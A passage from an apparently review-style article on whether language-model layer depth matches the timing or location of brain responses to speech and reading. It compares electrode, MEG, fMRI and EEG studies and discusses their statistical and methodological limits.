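| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

For predicted words, three of the four regions showed a clear order. The peaks were furthest apart in the temporal pole, where layer 1 peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word and layer 48 about 400 milliseconds after it. The team replicated the main result with Llama 2. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) replaced a wrongly drawn figure of the regional results but did not change them.

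The p-values, below 10⁻¹⁰ in most of these cases, overstate the certainty because they are calculated as if the 48 layers were independent observations, and neighbouring layers are not independent. Any smooth drift in peak times across the layers would give a high correlation, positive or negative. The consistent direction across three regions is more convincing, as is the effect of depth found by a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients.

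Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found the same pattern in many more models. Three people listened to 10 hours of audiobooks during MEG recording. The researchers then predicted model activations from the brain signal, the reverse of the usual regression, using nine layers from each of 22 models. Averaged over nine of the larger models, the correlation between layer depth and peak time was 0.99. The pattern appeared even in Mamba, which has no attention, but not in untrained models. It was substantially weaker in BERT and RoBERTa than in models that read only earlier words.

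### Similar scores at every layer

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, looked for an order across brain regions rather than over time. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and divided the brain into 416 regions. If model depth matches the brain's hierarchy, early layers should fit sensory regions best, and later layers should best fit regions that combine information from many sources.

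They found no such progression in multilingual BERT. Most pairs of layers had similar scores in most regions. The best layer for a region followed no consistent path from sensory to higher regions, and the patterns differed between languages. In Mandarin, early layers did best in part of the temporal lobe, while in French they did best in regions at the back of the brain that mainly handle vision. The layers' vectors did change steadily with depth, so the similar scores weren't due to nearly identical vectors.

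A repeat of the comparison in English used two decoders, GPT-2 and Mistral. In 12-layer GPT-2, 92.4% of layer pairs showed no significant difference in any region, and each of the other five pairs differed in only one. In Mistral, which has 7 billion parameters, 24.6% of layer pairs differed in at least one region. Layers 1 and 14 differed in the most regions, 58. Even so, Mistral's layers didn't progress from sensory to higher regions.

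Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores depend largely on information about word meaning that every layer keeps. Their results with FastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, support this. In English, FastText had an average score of 0.020, compared with 0.016 for multilingual BERT's input embeddings and 0.014 for its top layer. Context also contributed. In a joint regression, the top layer added predictive information beyond the embeddings in 46 regions, while the embeddings added nothing significant beyond the top layer. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two does better alone. Yang and colleagues write in the discussion that the top layer does, but the averages in their supplement are slightly higher for the embeddings.

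These scores are very small. A correlation of 0.014 corresponds to about 0.02% of the variation in the signal, although the average includes many regions that have little to do with language. With correlations this weak, the tests could easily miss a real difference between layers. FastText's advantage over BERT's embeddings was a quarter of the embeddings' score, yet it was significant in only 24 of the 416 regions. Finding no significant differences is therefore weak evidence that the layers fit the brain equally well. The lack of a consistent spatial order across three languages is a stronger objection to the hierarchy.

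### Could the recording method explain the disagreement?

| Study | Recording | Time step | Compared with depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Electrodes on the brain | 25 ms | Time of response | Deeper layers match later activity in three of four regions |
| Raugel and colleagues | MEG | 33 ms | Time of response | Deeper layers match later activity, most clearly in larger decoders |
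| Yang and colleagues | fMRI | 2 s | Brain region | No consistent order |

The podcast had about 5,000 words in 30 minutes, or one every 360 milliseconds. A single fMRI measurement therefore covers five or six words, and the blood response it tracks takes several seconds to rise and fall. fMRI would not detect the half-second shift in the temporal pole, so the fMRI results don't contradict the finding that deeper layers match later activity.

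Both results could be correct if the sequence unfolds over time within each region rather than from one region to the next. Goldstein and colleagues suggest something like this. They found that all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, but the layers fitted best at different times. If activity in such a region were averaged over several seconds, it might seem to match every layer about equally well.

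Slow recording can't explain everything, however, because the spatial version of the claim is about location, which fMRI measures well. Earlier fMRI studies reported that deeper layers fit higher brain regions, but Yang and colleagues point out that those studies defined the hierarchy in different ways. For example, some compared the embeddings with one deep layer, while others took the best-fitting layer for each region.

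The choice of models and context may also matter. Yang and colleagues gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, while Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL up to 1,023 earlier words. Multilingual BERT is also an encoder, and in the MEG study encoders showed a weaker time order than decoders, although small decoders did poorly too. Among Pythia models, the correlation between depth and time rose from 0.44 (not significant) at 14 million parameters to 0.96 at 12 billion. Mistral, the largest model in the fMRI study, likewise showed the most variation between layers. Using the same story, models and context length with both fMRI and electrodes would show how much of the disagreement comes from the recording method.

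### What a match in time leaves open

Suppose someone hears "The nurse thanked Maria because she had stayed late", and at the word "late", an early layer fits the brain's first response and a deep layer fits the response 400 milliseconds later. The later response might reflect the grammar of the clause, the reason it gives for the thanks, or just how expected the word was. The regression uses no linguistic labels, so the timing alone can't show which. To infer that the deep layer handles discourse, a researcher would also need evidence that the later response reflects discourse.

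Goldstein and colleagues tested labelled linguistic levels directly. They described each word by its sounds, its meaningful parts, its grammatical category and relations, and its meaning, the last taken from a program trained to recognise names. All four descriptions predicted brain activity to some extent, but the times at which they predicted it best did not follow the order of the levels. With only four levels, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant by the usual standard, so the test could have missed a real order. None of the descriptions covered discourse, and the team notes that other ways of encoding the levels might do better. Their study found the clearest order for layers but none for linguistic levels, and they doubt that each layer handles a single class of linguistic features.

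Context could produce the match without separate levels, just as it can change the order of tasks in probing. Raugel and colleagues varied the number of words they gave to Llama-3.2-3B. The correlation between layer depth and the timing of brain responses rose from 0.19 with no context to 0.93 with 1,000 words, and most of the increase came within the first 50 words. If deeper layers contain more context, and the brain also takes time to combine a word with what came before, depth and time will match whether or not either system separates syntax from discourse. But syntax and discourse need context too, so the match should also disappear without context if the hierarchy exists.

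A better test would change the content of the context but not its length. Researchers could keep each sentence intact and replace the sentences before it with others from the same story. This would preserve the sentence's grammar but break most of its links to the preceding text. If deep layers still matched late responses best, those links would not be necessary for the match.

Word predictability could also explain the match, especially in the electrode study. Goldstein and colleagues took each word's vector from the token before it, so that the model, like the listener, had not yet received the word. Early layers at that token mostly represent the previous word, while late layers represent a prediction of the next one. When the prediction is right, moving up the layers means moving from the previous word to the current one, which is also the order in which the listener hears them. The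 half-second shift in the temporal pole is not much longer than the average time between words.

The team tested a simple version of this explanation by replacing the 46 intermediate layers with straight-line mixtures of the first and last. The real layers gave a significantly stronger order than the mixtures, which rules out a steady change from one word to the other but not a more uneven one. For unpredicted words, the order vanished in the anterior temporal region but was just as strong in the frontal region as for predicted words. In the MEG study, the correlation was 0.92 for the most predictable quarter of words and 0.83 for the least predictable, and predictability had no significant effect on the layers' timing. Predictability may therefore contribute to the match, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

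The word "discourse" can also make brain evidence seem more specific than it is. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record one person's brain activity during about 51 hours of reading. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to identify the word being read from half a second of EEG. When the candidate words came from the same passage, accuracy was highest with layer 1 as the target, at 11.8 percentage points above chance, and fell to 7.6 points at layer 32.

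To measure information about the passage, the researchers swapped each word's decoded vector for that of another word from the same stretch of about 600 words, so that success couldn't depend on the word itself. The success rate after the swap rose with layer depth from 1.0 to 7.2 points above chance, and most of the effect remained when they used neighbouring passages that the person had read on different days. The team concludes that deep layers hold the "discourse state", but topic, vocabulary or style could identify a passage just as well as the links between its clauses. The experiment supports a shift from local to global information in one reader and one model, but it doesn't test whether discourse relations come after syntax.

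Even the best layer for decoding word identity depended on how common the word was. Decoding worked best with layers 1 and 2 as targets for common words and with layer 15 for rare words. When the decoder could also use the brain's responses to earlier words, the best layer for rare words was layer 8.

### What brain data can add

A probe can find information that plays no part in human comprehension. Comparing layers with brain recordings doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of labels, and it can show whether a difference between two layers corresponds to a difference in how people respond to language. Recordings with fine time resolution also show the order in which brain responses occur, which neither the model's layers nor labelled sentences can show.

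Researchers could learn more about linguistic levels from brain scores if they combined them with the removal methods used on BERT. They could delete syntactic information from a layer's vectors, recompute the brain score at each time point, and do the same for semantic roles and discourse relations. If removing syntax mainly lowered the match with early brain responses, and removing discourse relations mainly lowered the match with later ones, the levels would be ordered in time. The test would need the same controls as a removal experiment on the model alone.

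That experiment would still not test how the model itself computes. In *Linguistics and Human Brain*, a review of this field, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat a match between model layers and brain activity as evidence that models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing. They ask for behavioural, causal and other evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism. A poor match wouldn't refute the hierarchy either, because a model could compute syntax, semantics and discourse in strict order even if the brain handled them in parallel.
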